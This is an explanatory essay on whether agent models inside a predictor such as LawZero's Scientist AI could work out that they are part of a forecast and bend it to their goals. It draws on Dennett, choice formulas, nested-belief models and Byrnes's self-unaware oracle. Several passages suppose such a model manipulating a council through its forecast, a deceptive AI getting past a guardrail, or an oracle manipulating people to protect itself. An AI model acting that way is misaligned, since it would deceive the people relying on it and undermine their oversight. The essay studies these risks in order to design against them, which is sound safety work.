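# Whether a More Detailed Model of an Agent Is More Able to Model Its Own Situation

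## Models of agents inside a predictor

A predictor is a system that gives probabilities for statements about the world. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is building such a system, gives the example of someone typing in "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and getting back 0.05, the probability of rain that day. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for which word comes next in a text.

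A predictor needs a world model, which is a representation of what exists and how it behaves, to answer questions that its data do not settle. The world model includes weather, people, firms, governments and other AI systems. An agent model is the part of the world model that represents one agent and that the predictor uses to work out what that agent will do.

A predictor may model a person as a few goals and beliefs, or it may emulate her thinking step by step. People can think about their own circumstances, and a close enough copy of a person's thinking might do so too. The copy would be running inside a predictor whose answers depend on what the copy does, and some AI safety researchers worry that it could notice this and exploit it. There is disagreement about whether this risk comes from how detailed the copy is.

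A predictor that learns from human data can hardly do without models of agents. Most of what people have recorded is text, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents produce text for their own purposes, such as persuading or entertaining. The same sentence about a drug may appear in an advertisement and in a trial report, and how much it reveals about the drug depends on who wrote it and why. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which in turn affect what people say. Nobody observes those beliefs directly, so a predictor can only infer, with some probability, what a writer believed and intended.

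Many questions are directly about agents, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill. One strategy in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further by using predicted humans to solve problems. The user asks the predictor what humans would come up with if they worked on a problem without help from AI, then uses the answer.

### One adviser, modelled twice

Suppose an engineer has until the end of the month to recommend that a city council either repair or replace an old bridge. The council's staff ask a predictor how likely she is to recommend replacing it.

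The predictor could use a coarse agent model that includes her goals, her beliefs and how rational she is, but leaves out the steps of her thinking. She wants a safe crossing at the lowest cost over thirty years. She believes the steel is badly corroded. She usually picks the option that best serves her goal. On that description, replacement is the best option. A short formula converts its advantage into a probability that she will choose it, and the predictor outputs 0.8.

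Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the standard philosophical account of this kind of prediction, which he calls the intentional stance, and describes it alongside two other methods. In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its material constitution and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will behave as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

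Dennett also gave rules for filling in the beliefs. The predictor starts with the truths that matter to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as that someone the agent had reason to trust told it something untrue. The predictor first assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers that assumption as the case requires. The coarse model includes the adviser's belief about corrosion because the predictor reckoned that anyone with her inspection report would hold it, so the belief is an input to the model that the predictor ascribed to her.

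A detailed emulation reproduces the steps by which she perceives, infers and decides. The predictor runs the emulation on the inspection report. The emulated adviser sees that the worst corrosion readings all come from one sensor on the north pier. She remembers a sensor of that make failing on an earlier job, so she discounts the readings and settles on repair. Her belief that the steel is sound is a computed belief, because the agent model reached it by inference and nobody entered it. As a result, the predictor might output 0.3 where the coarse model gave 0.8.

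A predictor may rarely need a detailed model of a person, since Dennett thought the intentional stance worked on people almost all the time. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the event would be unprecedented, yet anyone could foresee the cabinet meeting, the suspension, the news conference and the editorials. The method is weak on fine detail, so it will not predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may well predict which side he takes. Dennett considered it a strength that the method works without regard to mechanism. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), applies the term "intentional system" to anything whose performance one can predict this way, "whatever its innards".

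Dennett considered an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict Wall Street particle by particle and would never need to speak of beliefs. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern. They could compute the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements would have placed the same order. He then compared a Martian with an Earthling. Both overhear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She is talking to someone who is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks them to pick up wine. The Earthling predicts at once that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, how the car brakes at a junction five miles away.

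The Martian's particle-level simulation of the broker would include whatever in the broker's brain does the thinking. It would therefore contain a detailed emulation of the broker, even though the Martian never set out to model a mind. Dennett did not pursue this consequence.

Limits on computing power push predictors toward the Earthling's method. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system with limited computing power will favour theories that take little computation to draw conclusions from. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but the calculations become unmanageable, so the system would favour chemistry for molecules and biology at larger scales. They do not apply the point to models of people, but it extends easily to them, and a world model would describe most people in a line or two. Such a short description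 is useful only while it predicts well. When the outcome depends on how the adviser reads one page about one sensor, the short description will keep getting her wrong, and a predictor with computing power to spare has a reason to emulate her. A capable predictor would probably contain both kinds of agent model.

### Representing, noticing, influencing

People who argue about agent models often treat three different abilities as one. Suppose the adviser knows that the council buys forecasts about her.

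An agent model represents the predictor if something in it stands for the predictor. This requires little detail. Even the coarse model of the adviser represents the predictor if its list of beliefs includes "the council consults a forecasting system".

To notice that it is inside the predictor, the agent model would have to work out which of the things in the world model it is, a task called self-location. It would have to conclude that its deliberation about the bridge is part of a forecast and is not taking place in an office. The living adviser may know everything about the predictor and never draw that conclusion, because it would be false for her.

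An agent model has influence, in the disputed sense, if what it does depends on how its behavior will affect the forecast. For example, an emulated adviser who wants a new bridge has influence if she chooses her recommendation according to how the resulting forecast will sway the council. Simply affecting the forecast is not enough, because every agent model does that when the predictor takes its answers from the model.

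A model can have one of these abilities without the other. An emulation might realise what it is and still assess the bridge exactly as before. A model might also have influence without noticing its situation. Suppose the predictor assumes that the adviser will do whatever gets the bridge built, and the forecast sways the council. The choice it predicts for her may then already take the forecast into account, although nothing in the model has inferred anything about where it is.

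On one view, coarse agent models are too simple to work out their own situation, so the danger begins with detailed emulation and increases with the level of detail. On the other view, the danger comes from ascribed optimization, the assumption in an agent model that the agent picks whatever best serves its goal, and a two-line description can contain that assumption as easily as an emulation can.

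A passage in Dennett's essay gives the first view some early support. He imagined improving a thermostat bit by bit, giving it vision to detect shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. The more ways such a device has of sensing and acting, the more closely its inner organisation fits its surroundings, until "if you change its environment, it will notice, in effect". The living adviser has this sensitivity, and a detailed emulation would copy it, but a list of her goals and beliefs lacks it. However, the emulation would be sensitive only to the inputs the predictor gives it, and if those inputs convincingly simulate an office, there may be no sign of its real situation to detect.

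### Scientist AI

The question about agent models matters in practice because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio means to rely on a predictor for important purposes. He founded LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build this predictor, which he calls Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so for now the question is about a design.

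The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues divides agency into affordances (the range of things a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI, the system they propose, keeps the intelligence. It can only give probabilities, and its designers try to train it never to acquire a preference about how the world turns out. A world model generates theories that explain the data. Each theory's weight rises with how well it fits the data and falls exponentially with its length, so ten extra bits of description cut its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system can model agents scientifically without being one, and the 2026 paper builds a formal safety argument around that claim.

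One planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail. When another AI system proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is low enough. To make that estimate, the predictor has to model the system it is checking, which may be capable and deceptive. If that model could distort the predictor's forecasts, the guardrail would fail against capable, deceptive systems, where people need it most.

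Before training, the design sorts every record into one of two forms, a step called contextualization. It records direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems as facts. It records nearly everything else as communication acts, which state that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, even though his claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model that learns to imitate this text would start repeating the claim, whereas a predictor trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who write it.

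To explain these records, the 2026 design adds an Explainer, a generative model that proposes unobserved statements that might account for what someone said. If the record reads "the adviser told the council that the north pier is sound", the Explainer must include "the north pier is sound" as one candidate. It may also propose that the adviser misread the report, or that she wants the repair contract to go to her old firm. The predictor assigns the probabilities and can average over several sets of explanations. This is one way agent models enter Scientist AI, as hypotheses about why somebody said something.

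Such explanations are almost inevitably coarse, because they are sentences about what a person wants and believes. The neural network that scores them is not limited to sentences, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it could contain internal representations that are never expressed in words. The network could therefore contain something more like an emulation of the person, even when the explanations are coarse and readable.

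The predictor is also part of the world it predicts, because a forecast that people read can change what it forecasts, as when a published election forecast shifts votes. The 2025 proposal dealt with this largely by having users leave the AI out of their questions or stipulate a world in which its output has no effect. The 2026 version includes the forecasts in its world model. Besides the predictor's estimate Q(y | x), the probability of y given x, the model has a variable Q̃(y | x) for the released forecast, which is the answer that the surrounding software gives out, if it gives one. Users can also ask about released forecasts, so the language contains forecasts about forecasts, without limit. Training must teach the predictor to answer questions of the form "if the released forecast were q, how probable would y be?" In such questions, the forecast can affect the future but not the data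 that the predictor learned from.

The software then looks for a number that stays correct once it is public:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here "do" means setting the released forecast to q and letting the effects follow. Suppose the adviser dislikes being predictable, and the chance that she recommends replacement is 0.9 minus half the forecast she reads. Releasing 0.8 would make the true chance 0.5. Releasing 0.6 would make it 0.6, so 0.6 is the consistent forecast. If she were instead deferential, recommending replacement nine times in ten after any forecast above one half and one time in ten after any forecast below it, then 0.9 and 0.1 would both be consistent. Accuracy could not then be used to choose between them, and the design leaves the choice to explicit rules in the surrounding software.

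LawZero treats these effects as simply more causal chains for the predictor to model. The variables represent the released numbers and their consequences. They do not by themselves describe the computation that produced the numbers, where any emulation of the adviser would run. But they put the predictor's output in the same world model as the adviser, so a model of her, coarse or detailed, may have to account for that output.

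## What "level of detail" measures

Suppose the council's staff ask for a more detailed model of the adviser. A programmer could replace the short formula with a simulation of the adviser's thinking, down to single neurons given enough computing power. She could remove the adviser's beliefs from the inputs and have the model compute them from the inspection report. She could add facts, such as the price of steel and the adviser's quarrel with the last contractor. Or she could add the adviser's beliefs about what other people think, including what the council expects the adviser to say.

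Each of these changes makes the model more detailed, and the programmer can make any one without the others. "Detail" therefore covers at least four things: the grain of the processing, the source of the beliefs (ascribed or computed), the amount of knowledge, and the nesting depth (the number of layers of agents modelling other agents). Anyone who claims that detailed models are more likely to represent their own situation has to say which of these is responsible.

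### Grain

The usual definition of emulation concerns the model's level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying whole brains in software uses "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces its internal causal dynamics. How detailed the copy must be depends on its purpose. A program that emulates an old computer copies the bits in memory and the rules for changing them. It can ignore the currents in the circuits, because the logic does not depend on their fine detail. The roadmap leaves open whether the brain also has a level below which detail can be ignored, and at what scale.

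The roadmap also distinguishes copying a brain from understanding one. A complete list of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes would be enough to run the copy, even if its builders did not know how the parts produce intelligence. Likewise, a predictor could contain a fine-grained model of the adviser even if nobody could identify what in the model represents her belief about the steel.

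Copies of people at that level of detail are a long way off. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, identifies whole-brain models only for a millimetre-long worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and considers none fully accurate. A basic model on the scale of a human brain ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. Schons classes language models as simulations because they match what people write without copying how a brain produces it. But an emulation of the adviser doesn't need to include individual neurons. The emulation that detected the faulty sensor copied how she reads, remembers and infers, which may be enough detail to predict a recommendation.

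### The exponential choice formula

At the coarse end, the short formula that turned the adviser's goals into a probability of 0.8 has a standard form:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning, where it is called Boltzmann rationality. Here a is the adviser's action, either replacing the bridge or repairing it, and P(a) is the probability that she recommends it. U(a) is the action's utility, meaning how well she can expect it to serve her goal, given what she believes. The exponential function, exp, turns a difference in utility into a ratio of probabilities. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the predictor scales the results to add up to one. β (beta) is her degree of rationality. When β is zero she picks at random, and as it grows she comes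 closer to always picking the best option.

Utility here is millions of dollars saved over thirty years. If the steel is badly corroded, replacement saves 2.5 more than repair; if it is sound, repair saves 2.5 more. The predictor models her as 90% confident that the steel is corroded, so replacement's expected advantage is 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 2. With β at 0.7, exp(0.7 × 2) is about 4, so she is about four times as likely to recommend replacement as repair, which gives a probability of about 0.8 that she recommends replacement. Raising β to 3 would raise that probability above 0.99.

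The formula has some theoretical support, since it can be derived by assuming as little as possible beyond what the observed behaviour implies, or by supposing that an agent must spend energy to find out which option is best. But people do not err at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to framing effects, loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, which push choices in a particular direction. β only sets how often the adviser misses the best option, so no value of β would make her suspect the sensor.

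A good fit doesn't settle what she wants either, a difficulty they also raise. If the predictor reverses the signs of both β and U, every predicted probability stays the same, but the predictor now describes a woman who wants the opposite and reliably acts against her own wishes.

### Ascribed and computed beliefs

The 0.9 in that calculation is an ascribed belief. A small addition lets the model compute it instead. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, kept the exponential formula and gave the agent Bayes' rule for revising her beliefs:

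p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

Here s is a possible state of the world and o is what the agent observes. The agent's new belief in s depends on how probable she thought s was beforehand, p(s), and on how probable o would be if s were true, p(o | s).

Suppose the adviser initially gives bad corrosion a probability of 0.2. A working sensor gives high readings with probability 0.9 on a corroded bridge and 0.025 on a sound one. High readings are therefore 36 times as likely if the steel is corroded, and they raise her belief to 0.9. Now suppose she thinks this sensor has a 0.75 probability of being faulty, and that a faulty sensor gives high readings with probability 0.9 whatever the steel's condition. A sound bridge would then produce high readings with probability 0.68, so they are weak evidence of corrosion and raise her belief only to 0.25. Putting that belief into the choice formula, with the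 same β, gives 0.29, close to the 0.3 from the step-by-step emulation.

Evans and colleagues specify a whole agent of this kind with five items: her initial beliefs, her utility function, her degree of rationality, how steeply she discounts the future, and a setting for how she predicts her own later choices. None of these resembles a brain, so an agent model can compute beliefs and still be very coarse-grained. The predictor still has to ascribe the initial beliefs to her, just as it would have to supply an emulation's memories before running the first step.

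An emulation may be able to reach conclusions that nobody listed in advance. The five-item agent could suspect the sensor only if somebody had included "the sensor is faulty" among the states she considers, because Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the listed states without adding new ones. The emulated adviser reached the same suspicion by remembering an earlier job. The same limit applies to self-location, since no evidence will lead a Bayesian agent to conclude that she is part of a forecast if that possibility is missing from her list.

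How much a modeled agent knows is independent of how detailed the model is. A predictor could use a coarse model of an agent that knows everything in an encyclopedia, with every entry supplied as an input rather than inferred. It could also emulate, neuron by neuron, a newborn baby who knows almost nothing.

### Nesting depth

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard mathematical description of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities with every observation, and picks the action with the best expected result. A plain POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) replaces that noise with models of the other agents. In its interactive POMDP, the agent is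 uncertain about both the physical state and which model of the other agent is correct.

Some of these models are subintentional, meaning they predict an agent's actions without ascribing beliefs or goals to it. The simplest gives every action the same probability. A more capable one is a finite-state controller, a machine with a few internal states and rules for moving between them, like a video-game guard who patrols until he sees an intruder, then chases him.

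Such models can predict surprisingly well. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many short programs that might explain an agent's past behaviour, then weighted each program by how well it fitted. A program for a pedestrian might be little more than "wait for the green light, then go". In a grid world and a household robot simulator, the method outperformed the alternatives, one of which inferred goals and beliefs, by as much as 50%. The grid world somewhat favoured programs because the researchers had written its artificial agents as finite-state machines, but the method also predicted human players about as accurately as other humans did. Agent models that contain no beliefs, about the predictor or anything else, may therefore be enough to predict much routine behaviour.

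An intentional model ascribes beliefs, preferences and rationality to an agent. In an interactive POMDP, the modeller, i, has beliefs about the world and about models of another agent, j. An intentional model of j includes j's beliefs about the world and about models of i, so i can appear in its own model of j.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Finding the prize earns 10 points, meeting the tiger loses 100, and listening for a growl loses 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose agent i knows that agent j has no idea where the tiger is. Then i can work out that j will listen and will afterwards believe the tiger is on the left with probability either 0.85 or 0.15. Since i cannot hear what j hears, it assigns a probability to each possibility. Its model of j therefore contains a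 computed belief, and tracking that belief helps i predict what j will do. In a three-step version where i starts out ignorant of j's beliefs, i can predict after one round that j will listen with probability 0.97. A model that treats j as noise keeps that probability at 0.8.

If j models i, who models j, and so on forever, nobody can compute the result exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi end the regress at level 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the physical world. An agent at level 1 also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and each further level adds another layer of models. At level 0, the adviser thinks only about steel and money. At level 1, she also has a view of how the predictor behaves, perhaps that it repeats last year's figure. At level 2, she believes that the predictor has a model of her.

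The computation required rises steeply with the number of levels, because an agent with M candidate models at each of l levels must solve on the order of M^l separate decision problems. With ten candidates and three levels, that is about a thousand. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to track nested beliefs by sampling them at each level, but their method does not reduce the number of possible plans.

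### A small model that contains its modeller

Deep nesting takes computation, but its description can be short. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through a case with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker may use one word to point out one of them. She imagines a literal listener who, on hearing "blue", gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. She chooses her word by the exponential formula, where a word's utility is the logarithm of the probability that this listener assigns to the right object. For the blue circle, she says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time. For the blue square, she says "blue" and "square" equally often.

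A second listener models this speaker, who is herself modelling a listener. When he hears "blue", he reasons that she would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle, so he gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. Apart from a list of which words fit which objects, the model has one adjustable number, the speaker's degree of rationality. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) points out that the process can repeat, with speakers reasoning about ever more sophisticated listeners. One more round raises the 0.6 to 0.64. The extra layers use the same rules as the earlier ones, so they increase the running time but add almost nothing to the model's description.

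The speaker imagines a listener who takes every word literally, which makes him a poor likeness of the real listener, who is modelling her. Any finite nesting of models has this limit. A model of the adviser can include a model of the predictor, but that inner model will be simpler than the real predictor.

An agent can contain a model of itself with just as little added detail. Evans and colleagues compare Alice and Beth, who both want to eat at a vegetarian café but find doughnuts tempting at close range. Alice takes the short route past the doughnut shop and gives in. Beth predicts that she would give in, so she takes the long way round. The two agent models differ only in the setting for how an agent predicts her later choices.

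### When an observer may attribute beliefs

It can be hard to tell what an agent model believes, especially if the model is fine-grained and nobody understands it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) offer one way to decide, based on a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance. They start from a system's policy, a full account of how it would act after any sequence of inputs. An observer then imagines an environment for the system and defines what would count as success there. The policy is optimal if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. If it is optimal, the observer may attribute the environment to the system as its beliefs and success as its goal. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

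Every system meets this condition for some environment. For any deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment in which the system has to do exactly what it does to have any hope of success. The observer can then say that an alarm clock "believes" it has to ring at seven. Many attributions usually fit the same behaviour. If a model of the adviser recommends replacement whatever its inputs, this rule lets an observer attribute either the belief that the steel is rotten or the belief that she is inside a predictor that rewards the word "replace". Behaviour that fits the second belief therefore does not show that the agent model has worked out where it is.

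An observer can even attribute learning to a system. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution of beliefs fits a system now, an updated version will fit after the next observation. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system has not succeeded yet, since otherwise its choices would no longer matter. The result can fail for systems with limited memory. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for any system that keeps a quantity within bounds, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can always interpret such a system as updating beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial.

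None of this requires the system to infer anything. McGregor and colleagues say that attributing a belief to an agent does not mean claiming that the agent reasons about it. To tell whether a belief is computed, one has to look at how the agent model runs.

### The farmer and the game theorist

Suppose a predictor emulates a fourteenth-century farmer down to his synapses, which is a very fine grain. The emulated farmer computes his beliefs, as when he looks at the sky and concludes that frost is coming. He knows a great deal about soil, animals and his neighbours. When he sells a calf, he considers what the buyer thinks he will accept, so his nesting depth reaches two. But neither layer contains the predictor, because he has no concept of a computer. His nearest idea is probably a God who foreknows the harvest. He could perhaps learn what a computer is if somebody explained it, but nothing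 in his present beliefs represents one.

Suppose the predictor describes a game theorist in three lines. She wants the council to replace the bridge. She believes that a predictor is forecasting her recommendation from a model of her, and that the council will read the forecast. She chooses by the exponential formula, with β = 3. The second line of this model represents both the predictor and the predictor's model of her, even though the model contains no thinking and almost no knowledge.

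| Agent model | Grain | Beliefs | Knowledge | Nesting depth | Represents the predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, short program | Coarse | None | None ascribed | 0 | No |
| Adviser, choice formula | Coarse | Ascribed | Steel and costs | 0 | No |
| Adviser, formula with Bayes' rule | Coarse | Computed from ascribed starting beliefs | Steel, costs and sensors | 0 | No |
| Farmer, full emulation | Very fine | Computed | Wide, with nothing about computers | 2 or more | No |
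| Game theorist, three lines | Coarse | Ascribed | Very little, but includes the forecast | 2 | Yes |

To get a prediction from the game theorist's three lines, the predictor has to work out which recommendation serves her best. She has only two options here, so it can compare their utilities without reproducing any of the steps a person would take to reach the same answer. For a hard enough problem, the calculation might come to resemble a game theorist's reasoning, even though the three lines are short. This is more of a concern when she is choosing among long plans, because the number of decision problems grows with every layer of nesting.

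## What an agent model needs in order to model its own situation

The three-line game theorist believes that a predictor is forecasting her recommendation from a model of her. This belief accurately describes the model's situation, but the living woman could correctly believe the same thing, so the belief alone does not make the model treat the situation as its own. For that, the model would also need to believe "I am that model". This further belief would affect the council only if it changed which recommendation the model picks.

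### Representing the predictor

The predictor has reason to include a line about forecasting in a coarse agent model whenever the living person plausibly holds that belief, for instance because the council's published accounts list a forecasting contract. The model can infer little about its own situation from a line that only mentions forecasting software. It also needs the information that the software works by modelling that person and that somebody acts on the result.

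To form the thought without such a line, an emulation needs what a person would need: the concept of a computer, some memory of hearing about forecasting systems, and an occasion to connect that memory with the bridge. The emulated farmer has none of these. An emulation of almost anyone who follows the news today would have the concept and the memory, though she might never connect them with her own work.

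### "I am inside it"

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn bag that he was making a mess. Then he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) takes from Perry (1979) and David Lewis (1979) the principle that referring to oneself differs from referring to the person one happens to be.

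Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact that an outside observer could state. One throws down manna from the tallest mountain, and the other throws down thunderbolts from the coldest mountain. Neither knows which one he is. The living adviser and her emulation could be in the same position. A complete description of the world would include a woman in an office reading an inspection report and a process in a data centre going through much the same reasoning. The emulation could know everything in that description and still not know which of the two it was.

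Some small language models have the information needed to describe an AI's day but do not apply it to themselves. When Šekrst asked one to write its own diary, it described a typical human day. When she asked it to write as a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries had the content one would expect of an AI.

The 2025 paper *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* likewise separates knowledge about systems like oneself from self-location, which it defines as knowing that certain facts apply to oneself and acting accordingly. This definition requires both belief and action, but an agent could have the belief without acting on it.

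*Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025) applies Lewis's account to information systems and adds a special sign that stands for the system itself, now. A coarse agent model would need something similar, such as an entry reading "I am the model inside the predictor". The predictor would have to ascribe that belief, but it would rarely have grounds to, because the entry is supposed to describe the living adviser, for whom it is false, and by Dennett's rules a false belief needs a special explanation. She might, for example, have read about the idea that we all live in a simulation and give it a chance of one in a hundred. The predictor would then record 0.01 for that idea along with her other beliefs, such as those about steel.

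An emulation would have to reach the belief by its own inference. It would need to identify its own present thinking, as people do all the time and a copy of a person's thinking presumably would too. It would also need to consider that this thinking might be happening inside a predictor, and find this likely enough to take seriously.

Marking something as one's own and using that mark can be separate mechanisms. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, a user's message or a system message. In 13 of 25 language models, the internal representation marked the model's own message as distinct from the other two. Only seven of those 13 could identify the message as theirs when asked, and no model without the mark could. The researchers then replaced the mark on the models' own messages with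 that of a user's message. In all seven set-ups they edited, the models stopped identifying the messages as theirs, answering "you" at most 7% of the time.

This mark indicates only which speaker in a conversation the model is. It matches the label on the message, even if the model never wrote the text, and it carries no information about running inside a predictor. It shows that a system can hold the information needed to tell "mine" from "theirs" without being able to report it.

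### From the belief to the choice

Suppose the evidence now favours repair, and that recommending repair is worth 1 more to the game theorist than recommending replacement, because her reputation depends on sound advice. She would still like a new bridge, and if the council forecasts that she will recommend replacement, it will set money aside to build one, which is worth 2 to her. Her degree of rationality, β, is 1.

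If the choice formula leaves out the forecast, replacement has an advantage of −1 and she recommends it with probability 0.27. If the formula counts the forecast as a result of her choice, the advantage becomes −1 + 2 = 1 and the probability rises to 0.73. Her list of beliefs can be identical in both versions, including her belief about where she is, but that belief has no effect unless the utilities depend on it.

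The formula that counts the forecast also describes the model's position rather than the living adviser's. The council reads the forecast before she makes her recommendation, so her recommendation cannot cause it, but the model's choice does produce it. In a coarse model, then, believing "I am inside the predictor" may amount to no more than calculating utility on the assumption that the choice sets the forecast, whether or not the belief is written anywhere in the model.

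If an emulated adviser concluded that she was part of a forecast, that conclusion would affect her choice through her own motives and reasoning. She would have to care about the bridge even though she will never cross it, realise that her decision will become the output, remember that the council reads the output, and work out which answer gets her what she wants.

It is hard for an agent to reason about its own choice as one more fact about the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and that knows its own program. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it can find a proof that taking the ten would bring nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does take the five, which makes "the agent takes the ten" false, and in logic a false statement implies anything.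 People take the ten without difficulty, but Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody yet understands what human decision-making does differently.

An emulation would choose the way humans do, however that works. A coarse model does not need this ability, because the predictor has already listed the options and worked out the outcome of each. The predictor can include in that calculation how the situation affects the choice, which the emulated adviser has to work out for herself.

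### An oracle with nothing to call "me"

One proposal for making predictors safe is to remove their self-location. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) describes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose world model gives no special status to the oracle, its parts or its effects. People would ask it for, say, the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and then test the treatment themselves.

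Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from news stories that an AI project is using that supercomputer, and describe the project accurately. On Byrnes's account, it will never conclude that the project is "me". He argues that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, and compares this to Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". Lewis's gods illustrate the same gap. Byrnes infers that the oracle would not manipulate people or protect itself, because it would not know that it could do anything.

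Byrnes withdrew one of his examples, Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that might have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. He had written that the resulting world model would never include the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction". He later noted that the method selects a program to make the predictions, and that it is not obvious whether this program would be self-unaware. The predictor might therefore have a concept of itself even if the search procedure that produced it does not.

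A commenter on the post doubted that anyone could build a self-unaware oracle. A system often predicts the world better if it models its own effects on the world, so training may well produce a system that does this. The commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from the problems of agency, but wrote that "we have no idea how to do this" and saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would be self-unaware.

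Byrnes replied that the post was brainstorming, and that he did not think his definitions were quite right or his arguments airtight. When a different commenter asked what such a system would make of people's writing about it, he gave a sketch that he called unrealistic. Designers would write out a vast collection of possible world models, each describing what exists and how things relate. None would contain an entry flagged "me", "my knowledge" or "my actions", so the word "me" would have nothing to refer to in them. A simple controller would do all the learning by running every model forward, comparing its prediction with the next piece of data, and shifting probability towards the models that did well. After 100,000 years' worth of video, it would output the best one. To verify such a system, he hoped that programmers could label some variables as information about the world and others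 as information about the system, then have software check that the two never mix. He was still trying to understand how to program this separation and whether a powerful system could work with it.

Byrnes's sketch shows that the idea is coherent, but it does not answer the first commenter's objection for systems trained today. In the sketch, the designers decide in advance what a hypothesis can mention. In a neural network, training determines what the internal variables represent, and nobody labels them. Li and colleagues counted 13 models with a mark for the self and 12 without, which suggests that such a mark is common but not inevitable. However, those models learned to play a speaker in a conversation, which gives them a use for the mark that an oracle might not have.

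Scientist AI represents its own released forecasts, so it does not meet Byrnes's definition if those forecasts have a special place in the world model. But the variable for a released forecast describes a published number as an outside observer would, and the predictor can handle questions about it without representing the number as its own.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post argued that self-awareness was the wrong thing to focus on. Storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" in a system's memory would not make it an agent, and a system that chooses its text for the predicted consequences is an agent with or without that sentence. On this view, agency depends on whether the system's world model represents its possible actions and whether the system chooses among them by their predicted results. Byrnes found this reasonable but remained unsure what would happen once a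 system that builds models included itself in them.

### People who say "me" inside the oracle

Byrnes's argument is about the world model as a whole, but the world model also contains models of people. To predict that the adviser will jump out of the way of a bus, a predictor has to represent that she believes the bus is coming at her, not just at some woman who fits her description. A world model with no "me" of its own would still contain many agent models that each have one.

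In a coarse model, this "me" is part of a third-person description and refers to the living adviser, because the predictor put it there to predict her. Adding facts about the predictor to her list of beliefs does not make "me" refer to the model, since nothing in the list draws inferences. The description therefore does not give a coarse model self-location unless the predictor ascribes the missing belief or writes that belief's effect into the utilities.

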